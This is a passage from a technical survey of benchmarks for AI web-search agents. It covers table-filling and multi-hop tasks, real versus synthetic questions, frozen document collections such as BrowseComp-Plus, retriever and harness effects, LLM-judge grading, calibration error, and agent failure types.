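| Claude Sonnet 4, several agents | 3.6% | 38.5% | 62.2% |
| One person | 20.0% | 69.2% | 82.4% |

In the versions with several agents, one agent divides up the task and others work on the parts at the same time.

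The low success rates are partly a matter of arithmetic. The concert table has 533 rows and five columns, or 2,665 cells. If an agent got each cell right with probability 0.999, and the errors were independent, the chance of a perfect table would be

0.999²⁶⁶⁵ ≈ 0.07.

This is the same formula as for a chain of hops, but errors in a table don't spread, so a wrong venue in row 40 has no effect on row 41. A table with one wrong cell is nearly as useful as a perfect one, but under the success rate it scores zero, the same as a blank page.

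The concert table is larger than most. Wong and colleagues put the average at 939 cells for English tasks and 2,001 for Chinese ones. Lan and colleagues give a much lower figure of about 450, so they must have counted differently. A few huge tables raise the averages, and about seven in ten tasks have fewer than 1,000 cells.

Repeated attempts improved cell scores much more than whole-table scores. When Kimi K2 attempted each task 128 times and only the best result counted, its cell F1 approached 80%, but it produced a perfect table on fewer than 20% of tasks. An agent can therefore find most of the facts in a table without getting the whole table right in any single run. Users couldn't get these scores in practice, because picking the best result requires the reference answer.

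People also struggle with these tasks. Ten volunteers each completed two, with any tools and no time limit, and only four of the 20 tables were perfect. Wong and colleagues say that several people checking each other's work can reach almost 100%, but the reference tables were made the same way, so the agreement is partly built in. If a reference table contains a single mistake, an agent that gets everything right will fail.

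By 2026, cell scores had risen a lot. OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, lists 84.0% as the best cell F1 in its own tests as of August 11, 2026, achieved by GPT-5.6 Sol with Perplexity's search engine. This score is comparable to the 62.2% from a year earlier, not the 5.1%, because it counts correct cells rather than perfect tables. The share of perfect tables can be much lower. The volunteers averaged 82.4% by cell, but four in five of their tables contained a mistake.

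### Building an answer from small questions

Answering a MoNaCo question can take a person days. For example, a reader needs facts from 719 Wikipedia pages to find out whether women in Europe are more likely to lead left-wing parties than right-wing ones. Wolfson and colleagues therefore divided each question among many workers.

Suppose the question is whether people in the Midwestern states support same-sex marriage more than people in the Deep South. Someone trained in the method writes a plan: list the Midwestern states, find the level of support in each, do the same for the Deep South, and compare the two. Crowdworkers then list the states. If they list 12 for the Midwest and five for the Deep South, a program generates 17 questions, one for each state's level of support. Workers look these up in Wikipedia and record the page and sentence, or the table column, that gives the answer.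 The program then does the comparison. It can perform 31 such operations, including counting, sorting and grouping.

The 1,315 questions produced more than 90,000 small ones. The average question needs 43.3 Wikipedia pages, although the median is only 12.

To check single-fact answers, the team had GPT-4o answer the same questions and sent disagreements to another worker. For lists, it required the items shared by two workers to make up more than 77% of the longer list, and kept only those items. This removes many mistakes, but also any correct item that one worker missed, so an agent that finds such an item will seem to have made an error. The team also reviewed the final answers to every question, which would catch obvious gaps but probably not one missing name in a list of 80.

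In the main test, which was closed-book, OpenAI's o3 had the highest F1 score, 61.2%, and answered 38.7% of the questions perfectly. GPT-5 scored 60.1%. Both models worked without search, so the scores measure recall and the ability to combine recalled facts.

Wolfson and colleagues ran two further tests with older models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1-405B. Giving the models all the right evidence raised their scores by about ten points, to at most 58.7%, so much of the difficulty remains even after a perfect search. Giving them the top 20 results of one keyword search lowered their scores by more than 12 points. One search is unlikely to cover a question about every party in Europe, and the irrelevant results seem to have kept the models from giving answers they could have recalled from memory, as also happened in LiveBrowseComp. None of the systems in these tests could search repeatedly, so the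 61.2% is not an upper limit for search agents.

About half of the questions have answers that will change, two-thirds of them every few years and the rest every year. Each answer comes with the date when workers recorded it, and anyone testing an agent on today's web would need to take that date into account.

### Grading without an answer key

Wolfson and colleagues needed two workers to agree on a list before using it to grade others, whereas Perplexity's *WANDR* has no fixed answer key. An agent submits its items along with the web pages that support them. In the public code, a program reopens those pages, matches different names for the same thing and removes duplicates. An OpenAI model then acts as judge.

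One WANDR task is labeled as being about former heads of research and development at drug companies. If an agent found someone the task's designers didn't know about, grading against a fixed list would mark that answer wrong. WANDR's grader can accept the name if the cited page supports it, and an agent that answers from memory still has to find such a page.

Checking the items an agent submitted is easier than identifying the ones it missed. Calculating the recall part of an F1 score requires a count or estimate of the items in a complete answer, so recall can be only as accurate as that number.

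gmagazine reports that the best system had an F1 of 0.363 on the lenient version of the score and 0.133 on the strict one. The main problems were finding the items in the first place and providing complete evidence for them. Perplexity's system came first here as well. The company has also used WANDR and WideSearch to promote a later product, which led on four of the five benchmarks in Perplexity's own comparison, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity's Search as Code lets AI models write their own search pipelines*.

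The grading may also favour Perplexity, even if nobody intended it, because the program opens the submitted pages through the company's own service. If that service can't load a page that a competitor's agent did read, the competitor may lose credit for a valid item. It isn't known how often this happens.

### What agents leave out

In all four benchmarks, agents lose many of their points because they don't cover everything the task requires. The evidence is clearest in WideSearch, where recall was lower than precision for every system that Wong and colleagues tested. A single agent using DeepSeek-R1 was right in 57% of the cells it filled in, but these correct cells made up only 37% of the cells in the reference tables.

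The row scores suggest that agents often miss whole rows. If 62% of the cells in a five-column table were right and the errors were scattered at random, only about 9% of rows would be entirely right. Claude Sonnet 4's row F1 was 38.5%, so its errors must be concentrated in certain rows, as they would be if it looked up some concerts or companies properly and never found others.

Whole columns can go missing too. One task was to list the top five universities in each of five subjects, with their rankings, websites, application deadlines and fees. Gemini 2.5 Pro searched for the top universities in each subject and then stopped, without searching for any deadlines or fees. Another task required growth rates for every country in sub-Saharan Africa. The model ran one search for them, got figures for the region as a whole, and gave up.

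Agents may search too little. People consulted an average of 44 web pages per WideSearch task, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, working alone, averaged 7.5 searches and opened fewer than two pages. The numbers aren't directly comparable, because search results include summaries of several pages, but 7.5 searches is very few for a table with hundreds of cells.

Dividing the work among several agents raised every model's cell F1 by three to seven points. Claude Sonnet 4 went from about 12 tool calls per task to 39. Its recall rose by 5.2 points and its precision by only 1.2, which suggests that the extra searches mostly found missing information. But more searching doesn't guarantee a higher score. When each model worked alone, ByteDance's Doubao in thinking mode ran almost three times as many searches as Claude and had a lower cell F1.

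Coverage is a problem even when a model doesn't search. Wolfson and colleagues had GPT-4o answer the list questions inside MoNaCo from memory. Its precision stayed between 75% and 80%, but its recall fell sharply as the correct lists got longer. The best model on the full questions, o3, also had lower recall (59.5%) than precision (68.1%).

DRACO's rubrics measure something similar to recall, although it has no recall score. Nearly all the criteria for factual accuracy are facts that a report has to include, and only about one in 50 is a penalty for a false claim. Perplexity's best system lost a third of its points for accuracy, mostly by leaving out required facts or getting them wrong, which the score doesn't distinguish.

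Users notice omissions less easily than errors. They can click on a citation and see that a contract value is wrong, but a missing contract has no citation to check. Nothing in MoNaCo's short answers shows that an item was missed, and how much harm this does depends on the question. An agent that overlooks ten Oscar winners will probably still name the most common professions among winners' fathers. But an agent asked for the youngest NBA team will get the answer wrong if it overlooks that team, however carefully it checks the others.

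## How real and synthetic questions differ

Few of the benchmark questions described so far are in users' original wording, so an agent that does well on them may do worse on the questions people actually ask. Search logs are the most direct record of those questions, but they contain only what people type into a search box.

### Multi-part questions in a search log

Natural Questions, a 2019 benchmark, consists of real Google searches, such as "Who lives in the imperial palace in Tokyo?" *Researchy Questions* (Rosset, Chung and colleagues, 2024) groups it with datasets of mainly factual questions whose answers usually fit in one sentence or paragraph. Most of its questions therefore need only one hop.

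Rosset and colleagues looked for harder questions in the log of a commercial search engine. They started with at least a billion queries and kept English questions that users had submitted at least 50 times and that led to clicks on at least two pages. They excluded searches for a particular website, product or place, as well as coding and medical questions. One classifier then removed questions with short factual answers, and a second kept those that seemed to need sub-questions. After merging duplicates, the team used GPT-4 to remove questions that were ambiguous, incomplete, loaded or unsafe to answer.

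| Stage | Queries left | Share of all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Questions found in the log | 15.7 million | 100% |
| No short factual answer | 1.0 million | 6.4% |
| Needs sub-questions | 146,000 | 0.9% |
| Duplicates merged | 102,000 | 0.65% |
| Released | 96,000 | 0.6% |

The final 0.6% is a poor estimate of how often people need several hops. The first classifier removes anything with a short factual answer, which would include multi-hop questions like the one about the lighthouse architect. The 50-use minimum removes very specific questions, and multi-hop questions tend to be specific. The team also admits that many of the shopping questions it excluded, such as which headphones are best, could have qualified.

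People also break up their information needs before they search. Sessions that included one of the selected questions averaged 13.5 turns, compared with 2.4 for all sessions. Part of this gap arises because longer sessions have more chances to include any given kind of query. But it also suggests that a complex need often appears in a log as a series of simple searches, though someone using an agent might state the whole need at once.

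The questions that passed the filter are broad, such as "are anti smoking ads effective" and "why is palm oil bad for the environment". GPT-4 split them into an average of 14.3 sub-questions each. Its counts are probably too high, since it split *HotpotQA* questions into an average of 3.8, although most of those combine only two facts. The sub-questions are often independent, like those about fares and traffic congestion in a question on the economic benefits of public transport. The original questions also have no single correct answer, which makes them more like DRACO's report tasks than like chains or hidden-answer puzzles.

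### What agents send to search engines

Search agents write their own queries to answer a user's question. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (Ning, Long and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 14.44 million requests that agents sent to DeepResearchGym, an open search service for researchers, between June and December 2025. A language model labeled a sample of sessions with two to ten queries. It classified about 89% as fact-seeking, 7% as needing reasoning, such as a comparison or several hops, and 4% as seeking instructions.

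The 7% may be too low because the log doesn't include the user's request, and a two-hop question can look like plain fact-seeking when only its two lookups are recorded.

It's also unclear how much of the traffic served real users. Ning and colleagues infer that benchmark runs don't dominate the log because fewer than 0.4% of a million sampled queries resembled a question from GAIA, FRAMES or two other benchmarks. But this comparison could miss benchmark runs, since an agent splits a benchmark question into smaller searches that may no longer resemble it. The requests came from only 558 internet addresses, an average of roughly 26,000 each, which looks more like automated experiments than people with questions.

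Pezzuti and colleagues ran two small open agents, Search-R1 and AutoRefine, on HotpotQA as well as about 96,000 Researchy Questions and 101,000 Bing searches. For each run, they recorded the starting question, every query the agent made, the documents each query returned, and the agent's reasoning and answer.

About 16% of the original questions contained a spelling mistake, compared with 5% of the agents' queries. Words such as "who" and "why" were 25% to 50% less common in the agents' queries. The agents also reused vocabulary more, partly because several searches for one question share its words.

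The 7-billion-parameter version of Search-R1 wrote searches averaging about 8.4 words for *HotpotQA* questions, which average 15.7 words. On the other two sets, its searches were almost as long as the original questions. This suggests that the agent splits two-hop questions and searches for simpler ones nearly word for word.

When a search hadn't settled the question, people in a 2006 log study often asked for more results or moved to a new topic, whereas the agents tended to rewrite the query or return to an earlier one. None of the agents had more than 7 billion parameters, so larger models may well search differently.

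Questions for testing an agent should resemble what users write, including misspellings. The agent writes its own queries to the search engine, so a test of the search engine should use queries like those.

### Benchmarks that mix the two

People sometimes ask questions that look like hidden-answer puzzles, usually because they have forgotten a name. In *Browsing Lost Unformed Recollections*, Kannappan, CH-Wang and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, BLUR, from such lapses. They asked paid annotators to think of something whose name they had struggled to recall and to describe what they remembered. One annotator described *Hho the Snowman: The Great Journey* as a book from 2017 with a snowman looking over mountains on its cover, by someone who had also co-written *Conversaciones para Triunfar*. About a quarter of the questions come with a file, such as a photograph or a sound recording.

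A second annotator then tried to find the answer from the description alone. If the two disagreed, the team showed the second annotator the writer's answer and search steps, and kept the question only if the second annotator accepted the answer and could explain the mistake. The 573 questions that passed have reliable answers, but the check removes memories too vague or mistaken to identify one thing, as those in real forum requests often are.

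The second annotators found the answer on their first attempt for 98% of the questions, while the best agent in early 2025 scored 56%. The human figure is somewhat inflated because the team discarded questions on which the two annotators couldn't agree. Parametric knowledge also helps here, as it does on BrowseComp, and OpenAI's o1 scored 49% without tools.

*iAgentBench* (Dammu, Roosta and colleagues, 2026) takes only its topics from the real world. A program picks events from GDELT, a database of news coverage, which is only an indirect guide to what people look up. The program then collects web pages on each event, extracts claims from them and groups the claims into themes. A language model writes a question that links at least two themes, for instance by asking what decision led to a later response.

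Three other models judge the question, which should become unanswerable if they remove either all the evidence for one theme or the claims that connect the themes. This check resembles MuSiQue's shortcut filter, but it covers only the evidence that the program collected, so an agent could still find one news article that explains the whole story. The judges also decide whether the question sounds like something a user would ask, so models set the standard for what counts as natural.

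*iAgentBench* takes its topics from the news, but models can still answer many of its questions without search. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 58.4% of 500 questions right with no tools and 64.8% with one page of search results. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be hard for earlier models, one page of search results raised its score from 24% to 74%. The model may have seen some of the *iAgentBench* news events in training, and some answers may be easy to guess from the question.

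*NEEDLE*, by Gusev, Petri and Styskin, tests search engines instead of agents. A program generates four groups of queries from fresh data, covering news, company finances, research papers and law. A fifth group contains real agent queries with rare words, drawn from public logs including DeepResearchGym's. The benchmark reruns every day or every hour with new queries, which leaves little to memorize.

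The engines did worst on the agents' queries, and Gusev and colleagues conclude that engines do worse as test queries get closer to real agent traffic. But they picked the agents' queries for their rare words, which would make them hard no matter who wrote them. They also work for Keenable, which sells search to agents, and their results put its engine first, one point ahead of the next.

### The case for each source

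In *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, Kucia and Gawlik (2026) collected synthetic and real questions for the same university chatbot in Warsaw, so the two kinds can be compared directly. Google's NotebookLM generated the synthetic questions from the chatbot's source pages, and students supplied the real ones when asked what they had recently needed to know.

| | 1,851 generated questions | 322 student questions |
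|---|---|---|
| Average length | 15.7 words | 6.8 words |
| Questions about class schedules | 8.3% | 27.0% |
| Different source pages needed | 165 | 53 |
| Share needing the three most-used pages | 15.1% | 44.4% |
| No single fixed page to check against | 0% | 49% |

The page counts for students cover only the 165 questions that the researchers could match to a page. The students may also have written less in a survey than they would to a chatbot. Even so, the differences are large, and some would be hard to guess. For example, the generator wrote no questions in the academic calendar category, which accounted for 7.5% of the students' questions.

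The 49% is both a strong argument for using real questions and the main obstacle to using them. A student who writes "Timetable?" hasn't said which course. A good assistant would ask, or look up live information, and a benchmark made only of answerable questions doesn't test for either. But these questions have no reference answer to grade against, so Kucia and Gawlik left them out of their search test. Rosset and colleagues likewise dropped ambiguous queries. DRACO and LocalSearchBench instead filled in missing details, partly by guesswork.

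Search companies rarely release full logs for privacy reasons, so outsiders can't check whether a sample of questions is representative or how much rewriting changed it. Paying people to write questions, as for BLUR and MoNaCo, avoids this problem, but the questions people think of when asked may differ from those they need answered in daily life.

Researchers can control how synthetic questions are built. The K2-Horizon generator can add a hop without disguising another name, so if scores fall, researchers know what changed. They also know the intended chain and can often see which hop failed. A team can generate thousands of questions and replace them with questions on newer material once the answers have leaked.

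The drawback of synthetic questions is that they cover whatever the source material makes easy to connect. Wikipedia links and knowledge graphs connect named entities, so the questions built from them are puzzles about albums and performers. These puzzles are a poor test of how an agent weighs the evidence on anti-smoking ads or handles a request that leaves out essential information.

### Whether one kind predicts results on the other

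These differences would matter less to someone choosing a system if both kinds of question ranked systems in the same order. Researchers often measure this with Kendall's τ. For every pair of systems, they check whether the two question sets agree on which is better. If C pairs agree, D pairs disagree and there are no ties, then

τ = (C − D) / (C + D).

Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1.

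Search systems can rank similarly on real and generated queries. *Synthetic Test Collections for Retrieval Evaluation* (2024) compared systems from a 2023 public evaluation on both and found a rank correlation of τ = 0.8151, which means that about 91% of pairs of systems kept their order.

The results are less encouraging for systems that also write an answer. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025) tested systems that search once and pass the results to a language model. When only the search settings changed, human and generated questions mostly gave similar rankings, with an average τ of 0.67 to 0.84 on three measures of how closely answers matched the reference. When the language model changed instead, the rankings often had little in common, and some were partly reversed. The paper suggests that the generated questions were too simple and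 specific, and that GPT-4o, which wrote them, may have favored answers in its own style.

That experiment was small. The search comparison had only four systems, or six pairs, so a single swapped pair lowers τ from 1 to 0.67. The model comparison had at most ten pairs.

Kucia and Gawlik tested the effect of adding keyword matching to one search engine. Its success rate rose from 84.9% to 89.6% on generated questions but fell from 54.5% to 52.7% on student questions. They report this as a reversal, but the drop is only three questions out of 165, so the student result is better read as a tie. The generated questions were still misleading, because the gain on them didn't appear on the student questions, and keyword matching made each search take 1.7 times as long.

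None of these three studies tested search agents, and van Elburg and colleagues left out multi-hop questions. But they found generated questions unreliable for comparing language models, which is mostly what agent leaderboards do. A model's lead on LoHoSearch is therefore weak evidence that it would also do best on its users' questions.

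## Where agents search and how their answers are scored

Leaderboards usually list scores by model, but a score also depends on the search tool and the grader. Changing the search tool alone can reverse a ranking. For *HyperBrowseComp*, Aji, Ramadhan and colleagues (2026) wrote 423 very hard questions in 13 languages and gave them to five models on the live web. Each model searched with its own company's built-in tool, and the three shown here also searched with a tool from Exa, a search company.

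| Model | Built-in search | Exa |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31.7% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.5% | 18.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.2% | 26.7% |

GPT-5.6 Sol ranked last of the three models when they used built-in search and first when they used Exa. Aji and colleagues think the Gemini models have adapted closely to Google's services, such as its search engine and YouTube. That is plausible, since 39% of the questions involve video.

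### The live web or a frozen collection

Xi, Lin and colleagues (2025) argue in *InfoDeepSeek* for testing on the live web, because agents in everyday use face dead links, edited text, fluctuating search rankings and an enormous number of pages. Testing on a small, fixed collection of pages covers hardly any of this.

The drawback is that an agent's score can change even if the agent stays the same. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues point out that pages and rankings change, and that commercial search services don't disclose how they choose results. Developers also run the same benchmark in different ways. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centered models, warns that its BrowseComp scores are not strictly comparable because the harness differs between models.

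The alternative is to have every agent search the same frozen collection of documents. Researchers can then rerun a test years later, or change one part of the system and see how that affects the results. They can also mark the documents that contain the evidence, which is impractical on a web that keeps changing.

### Building BrowseComp-Plus

*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) turned BrowseComp into a benchmark of this kind, with 830 of the original 1,266 questions and a collection of 100,195 web documents.

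BrowseComp supplied questions and answers but no sources. Chen and colleagues therefore gave each question and its answer to OpenAI's o3 and asked it to find web pages that supported each clue. The model produced no usable evidence for 124 questions. For another 137, the team couldn't download at least one of the pages it cited.

Fourteen university students spent more than 400 hours checking the remaining 1,005 questions. For every clue, they had to highlight the supporting text, because it would have been too easy to skim if they only had to confirm a match. They also judged whether the clues and documents together were enough to answer the question. If not, they searched for at least 20 minutes before giving up on the question. The team later compared samples of the students' work and found more than 80% agreement.

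The checks also exposed errors in BrowseComp itself. One question treats the author of a book and an actor with the same name as one person. The team removed 13 questions with ambiguous or multiple answers and 42 that depended on distances in Google Maps, which a collection of documents can't supply.

Each question has an average of 6.1 evidence documents. Of these, 2.9 are gold documents, which contain the answer itself, though not always word for word. If a question asks how many papers someone has published, for example, a web page listing seven papers counts as gold even if the number seven doesn't appear on it.

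A collection containing only evidence would be too easy to search, so the team added hard negatives, which are documents that look relevant but don't support the answer. GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler ones, and the team searched Google for each one and collected the resulting pages. This produced about 76 negatives per question.

BrowseComp-Plus checked its evidence by giving GPT-4.1 all the evidence documents for each question. The model answered 93.5% correctly, and annotators confirmed that the documents were sufficient for the rest too. A low score on BrowseComp-Plus therefore can't be due to answers missing from the collection, which is hard to rule out for LoHoSearch.

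The relevance labels are less complete than the answers because nobody can check 100,195 documents against 830 questions, so some useful documents are probably labeled irrelevant. The evidence may also overrepresent pages that o3 finds easily, although annotators replaced many of o3's choices.

### One model with two retrievers

A retriever is the part of a search tool that picks documents for a query. BM25, a long-established retriever, ranks documents by how many of the query's words they contain, giving rare words more weight. An embedding retriever uses vectors to compare meanings, as LocalRAG does. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-5 with each kind. Every search returned the first 512 tokens of each of the five top-ranked documents.

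| Retriever for GPT-5 | Correct | Searches per question | Evidence recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.2% | – | – |
| BM25 | 55.9% | 23.2 | 61.7% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 70.1% | 21.7 | 79.0% |

Evidence recall is the share of a question's evidence documents that the agent's searches returned. The embedding retriever found more of these documents with fewer searches, which cut the cost of the whole test from about $400 to $361. The effect was proportionally larger for weaker models. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, went from 14.3% to 36.8%.

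With Google's search service, GPT-5 scored 59.9%, about ten points below its score with the embedding retriever. This suggests that the frozen collection, when searched with a good retriever, is easier to search than the web.

The comparison understates how well keyword search can do. Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026), in *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini*, note that BM25's default settings suit short passages, whereas documents in this collection average more than 5,000 words. They changed the settings that control how much repeated words count and how strongly length lowers a document's rank. They also let the agent browse up to 1,000 results and open whole documents. GPT-5 with BM25 then scored 74.6%, compared with 58.3% for the original run graded by the same judge.

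Much of this gain probably came from the settings. In a separate test on 100 questions, changing only the settings raised GPT-5.4's score from 64% to 82%. Hsu and colleagues chose the settings using questions from the benchmark itself, so they might help less elsewhere. Even so, the original 14-point gap compared an embedding retriever with a poorly configured version of BM25 keyword search.

### Scores in late 2026

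By November 2026, the best agents had little room left to improve on BrowseComp-Plus. In *CORE*, Vuong, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 in three harnesses, including their own, on BrowseComp-Plus and two related benchmarks with larger document collections.

| Benchmark | Questions | Documents | Tongyi DeepResearch | OpenResearcher | CORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | 830 | 100,195 | 84.7% | 91.5% | 94.9% |
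| BrowseComp-Wikipedia | 232 | 6.1 million | 30.2% | 42.7% | 51.3% |
| BrowseComp-Plus questions on ClimbMix | 57 | 553 million | 50.9% | 56.1% | 68.4% |

Changing only the harness shifted the BrowseComp-Plus score by ten points. CORE, one of the three harnesses, searches long passages but returns only the most relevant snippet from each, and the agent can ask for more of the surrounding text. Unlike the other two, it also re-ranks the passages with a second model.

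Scores were much lower on the larger collections, but the questions also differed, so size can't account for the whole drop. Chen and colleagues had tested size separately by adding more than nine million documents to their own collection. The score of Qwen3-32B, a weak searcher, fell from 10.4% to 7.1% with the embedding retriever but rose from 3.5% to 5.4% with BM25.

A newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, does better on ClimbMix, the collection Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues used for their audit. It scored 85.0% with search on the 80 BrowseComp-Plus questions they kept. It also scored 52.5% without any tools, so many of its correct answers may have depended little on search.

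### Storing the web

*Deep Research Bench* (Bosse, Evans and colleagues, 2025) has 89 research tasks in eight categories, with answers that skilled people worked out carefully. It freezes the evidence by having agents search RetroSearch, a large store of scraped web pages, instead of the live web.

Bosse and colleagues found that agents performed about equally well on stored web pages and on the live web. This is important evidence for the method, because stored pages let researchers test new models on the same material as old ones but are useful only if they don't distort the results. Results may differ more over time if newer agents look for pages that nobody stored.

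BrowseComp-Plus marks the evidence, so researchers can see what an agent failed to find. WebDetective, another benchmark, goes further by masking parts of a copy of Wikipedia to control which routes lead to the answer.

### From matching words to LLM judges

The simplest grading rule is exact match, which gives an answer 1 if it equals the reference and 0 otherwise, usually after removing capitals and punctuation. Token F1 is the word-overlap score that *HotpotQA* uses. Suppose a question asks when the lighthouse architect died, and the reference is "12 March 1934":

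| Answer | Exact match | F1 | Actually right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 12, 1934 | 0 | 1.00 | Yes |
| 13 March 1934 | 0 | 0.67 | No |
| 12/3/1934 | 0 | 0.00 | Yes |

The second answer shares two of its three words with the reference, so its precision, recall and F1 are all 2/3, even though its date is wrong. The third answer gives the right date but scores zero.

Researchers still use both exact match and F1. *CAFE* (2026), a paper on training search agents, reports that its best model scored 7.7% on BrowseComp-Plus by exact match and 10.6% by F1. Neither figure is comparable with the scores above, which come from LLM judges.

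In BrowseComp-Plus, the judge receives the question, the agent's response and the reference answer. It is instructed to extract the final answer and decide whether it matches the reference, allowing a small margin for numbers, without trying to solve the problem itself. The judge therefore doesn't need subject knowledge, but it does need to recognize equivalent answers.

The choice of judge still matters. Researchers have graded the same GPT-5 answers in four ways:

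| Grader | With BM25 | With Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference text appears in the response | 51.7% | 65.2% | 13.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 55.9% | 70.1% | 14.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 57.6% | 71.7% | 14.1 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 58.3% | 73.0% | 14.7 |

Depending on the judge, the score for one set of answers varies by almost eight points, but the gap between the retrievers barely changes. It is therefore safe to compare scores from the same judge, but risky to compare scores from different papers, which may use different judges. The benchmark's own paper uses GPT-4.1 for its main results, while *Self-Evolving Search Index* (2026) names Qwen3-32B as the judge in the official protocol. Tevatron, a search-research project, hosts a results table for the benchmark that includes scores from both judges for many runs.

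Judges agree most when answers are short and clear. In *HyperBrowseComp*, each model graded its own answers, yet switching the judge changed overall scores by at most 0.8 points. In DRACO, where the answers are long reports, switching the judge changed the leading system's score by 20 points.

Agreement between judges doesn't prove that they are right, because they may make the same mistakes. A better check is to have people grade a sample without seeing the judge's verdicts. Simple agreement can be misleading here. If people mark 10 answers in 100 as correct, a useless judge that rejects everything agrees with them 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

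κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance. The useless judge has pₒ = pₑ = 0.9, so its κ is 0. A perfect judge scores 1. Chen and colleagues inspected verdicts by hand and found that LLM judges coped better than text matching when an answer and its reference had different formats.

### Partial credit and the steps behind an answer

A list can be partly right, unlike a single date. If the correct answer has four names and an agent gives three of them with no mistakes, its precision is 1, its recall is 0.75, and its F1 is 0.86. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues would give it zero, because their rule, like WideSearch's success rate, requires everything to match. DRACO's weighted rubric gives partial credit for reports, and WANDR's grader reopens the cited pages to check each item.

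Some researchers also grade the agent's trajectory, because none of these scores shows where a search went wrong. Hsu and colleagues record which documents a search returned, which ones the agent saw excerpts from, which it opened and which it cited. With GPT-5.5, searches returned 94.7% of the evidence documents, the agent saw excerpts from 73.6%, and it opened or cited 58.9%. Most of the evidence documents it didn't open or cite were therefore in its search results.

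Counting the relevant documents an agent retrieves works less well in a large collection, where many pages state the same fact. On ClimbMix, GPT-6.1 Sol retrieved 12.1% of the relevant documents for the 80 BrowseComp-Plus questions, but its score for supporting the hops was 75.5%. The hop score is more informative because an agent needs only one good source for each hop. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues keep the list of hops private so that developers can't tune agents to it.

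On the live web, there is no complete list of relevant documents. Xi and colleagues instead ask the agent to select and rank up to five pieces of evidence, then test whether a model can answer from the first k pieces alone. The share of questions it gets right is called information accuracy, or IA@k. They compare the best such score with ACC, the accuracy when the model sees everything the agent found:

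evidence utilization = max IA@k / ACC.

If the model answers 40% of questions from everything the agent found and at most 30% from the evidence it selected, utilization is 0.75. This means the agent found useful material but left some of it out of its selection. A separate compactness measure divides the number of pieces selected by the number of pages that human annotators needed, with a penalty for wrong answers. Both measures can mislead, because a model that already knows the answer can make poor evidence look sufficient.

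Trajectories are often too long for people to read in bulk, so Bosse and colleagues automated part of the review, checking for hallucinations (invented information), problems with tool use, and forgetting.

### Calibration error

Many benchmarks also ask an agent how confident it is, so that researchers can compare its confidence with its accuracy. Chen and colleagues follow the method of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, which groups answers with similar confidence and computes

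calibration error = √( Σ (n_b / N)(acc_b − conf_b)² ).

Here N is the number of answers, n_b is the number in group b, acc_b is the share of those that are correct, and conf_b is their average confidence.

Suppose an agent gives ten answers. It is 90% confident in five, of which three are right, and 50% confident in the other five, of which two are right. The gaps are 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, so the error is

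√(0.5 × 0.3² + 0.5 × 0.1²) = √0.05 ≈ 0.22,

or 22 percentage points. Another common version averages the gaps without squaring them, which gives 20 points here, so papers need to state which they use.

A low calibration error doesn't make an agent useful. An agent that is right 10% of the time and always reports 10% confidence has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence doesn't help identify the correct answers. The error also depends on the search tool. GPT-5's was 13.5 points with BM25 and 9.1 with the embedding retriever.

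### What a fair comparison holds fixed

To compare harnesses, Vuong and colleagues kept the model version, its settings, the questions, the documents, the index, the judge and the context limit the same. To compare models, researchers would fix the harness and search tool instead, though a shared tool may still suit one model better than another, as Exa did in *HyperBrowseComp*. Testing models with their built-in search is more useful for someone choosing which product to buy, but it can't show how much of one product's lead comes from the model.

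Knowing the model, retriever and judge isn't enough to explain a score. In the table hosted by Tevatron, the open model gpt-oss-120b scored 44.1% in August 2025 and 57.0% in December 2025 with the same retriever and reasoning setting. Its searches per question rose from 18 to 42, so the setup had evidently changed, but the table doesn't identify the harness for either run.

Scores also depend on limits on time and tool calls, and on how unfinished runs are counted. When Aji and colleagues ran Gemini 3.7 Flash in OWL, a harness with several cooperating agents, 93 of the 423 runs failed for technical reasons. Counting those runs as wrong gave a score of 17.7%, while leaving them out gave 22.7%. The first figure is more useful to someone who needs an answer, and the second is closer to what the model can do when the software works.

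Small question sets make results uncertain, however well the comparison is controlled. CORE's 12-point lead over OpenResearcher on ClimbMix with GPT-5.4 amounts to seven questions out of 57.

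## Failures in planning and searching

Some runs fail before the agent finds the evidence it needs. The agent may split the question wrongly, leave a condition out of a query, settle on the wrong candidate, or need a page that its tools can't open. Several benchmarks from 2026 record enough of each run to distinguish these failures.

### Failure types in K-BrowseComp

*K-BROWSECOMP* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) presents 400 questions that agents have to answer from Korean web pages. People wrote 300 of them, in two formats. In the 160 questions the team calls multi-hop, each lookup depends on an earlier one. In one, the agent must find the 13th poem in the tenth collection of a poet who is identified only through a question in a 2018 mock exam. In the other 140, called parallel-branching, the answer must meet several conditions at once. One of these describes a song by its place on a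 2025 album, the length of its title and a word that occurs seven times in its lyrics. Every question needs at least four steps or conditions.

GPT-5.5 got 45.67% of the hand-written questions right, compared with a reported 84.4% on BrowseComp. Lee and colleagues allowed only ten searches per question, which may explain part of the difference. GPT-5.5 averaged 9.2 searches when it was wrong and 7.1 when it was right, so many of its failed runs must have reached the limit.

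The team read failed runs and sorted the errors into nine types. Claude Opus 4.7 then used this list to write another 100 questions, each aimed at one type. It kept a question only if GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash both failed it, and it labeled those failures itself, sometimes with more than one type.

| Type | What goes wrong | Synthetic questions |
|---|---|---|
| F0 | The run breaks off or gives no valid answer | Not targeted |
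| F1 | The first searches go in a useless direction | 1 |
| F2 | The agent can't get at evidence because of how a page is built | 14 |
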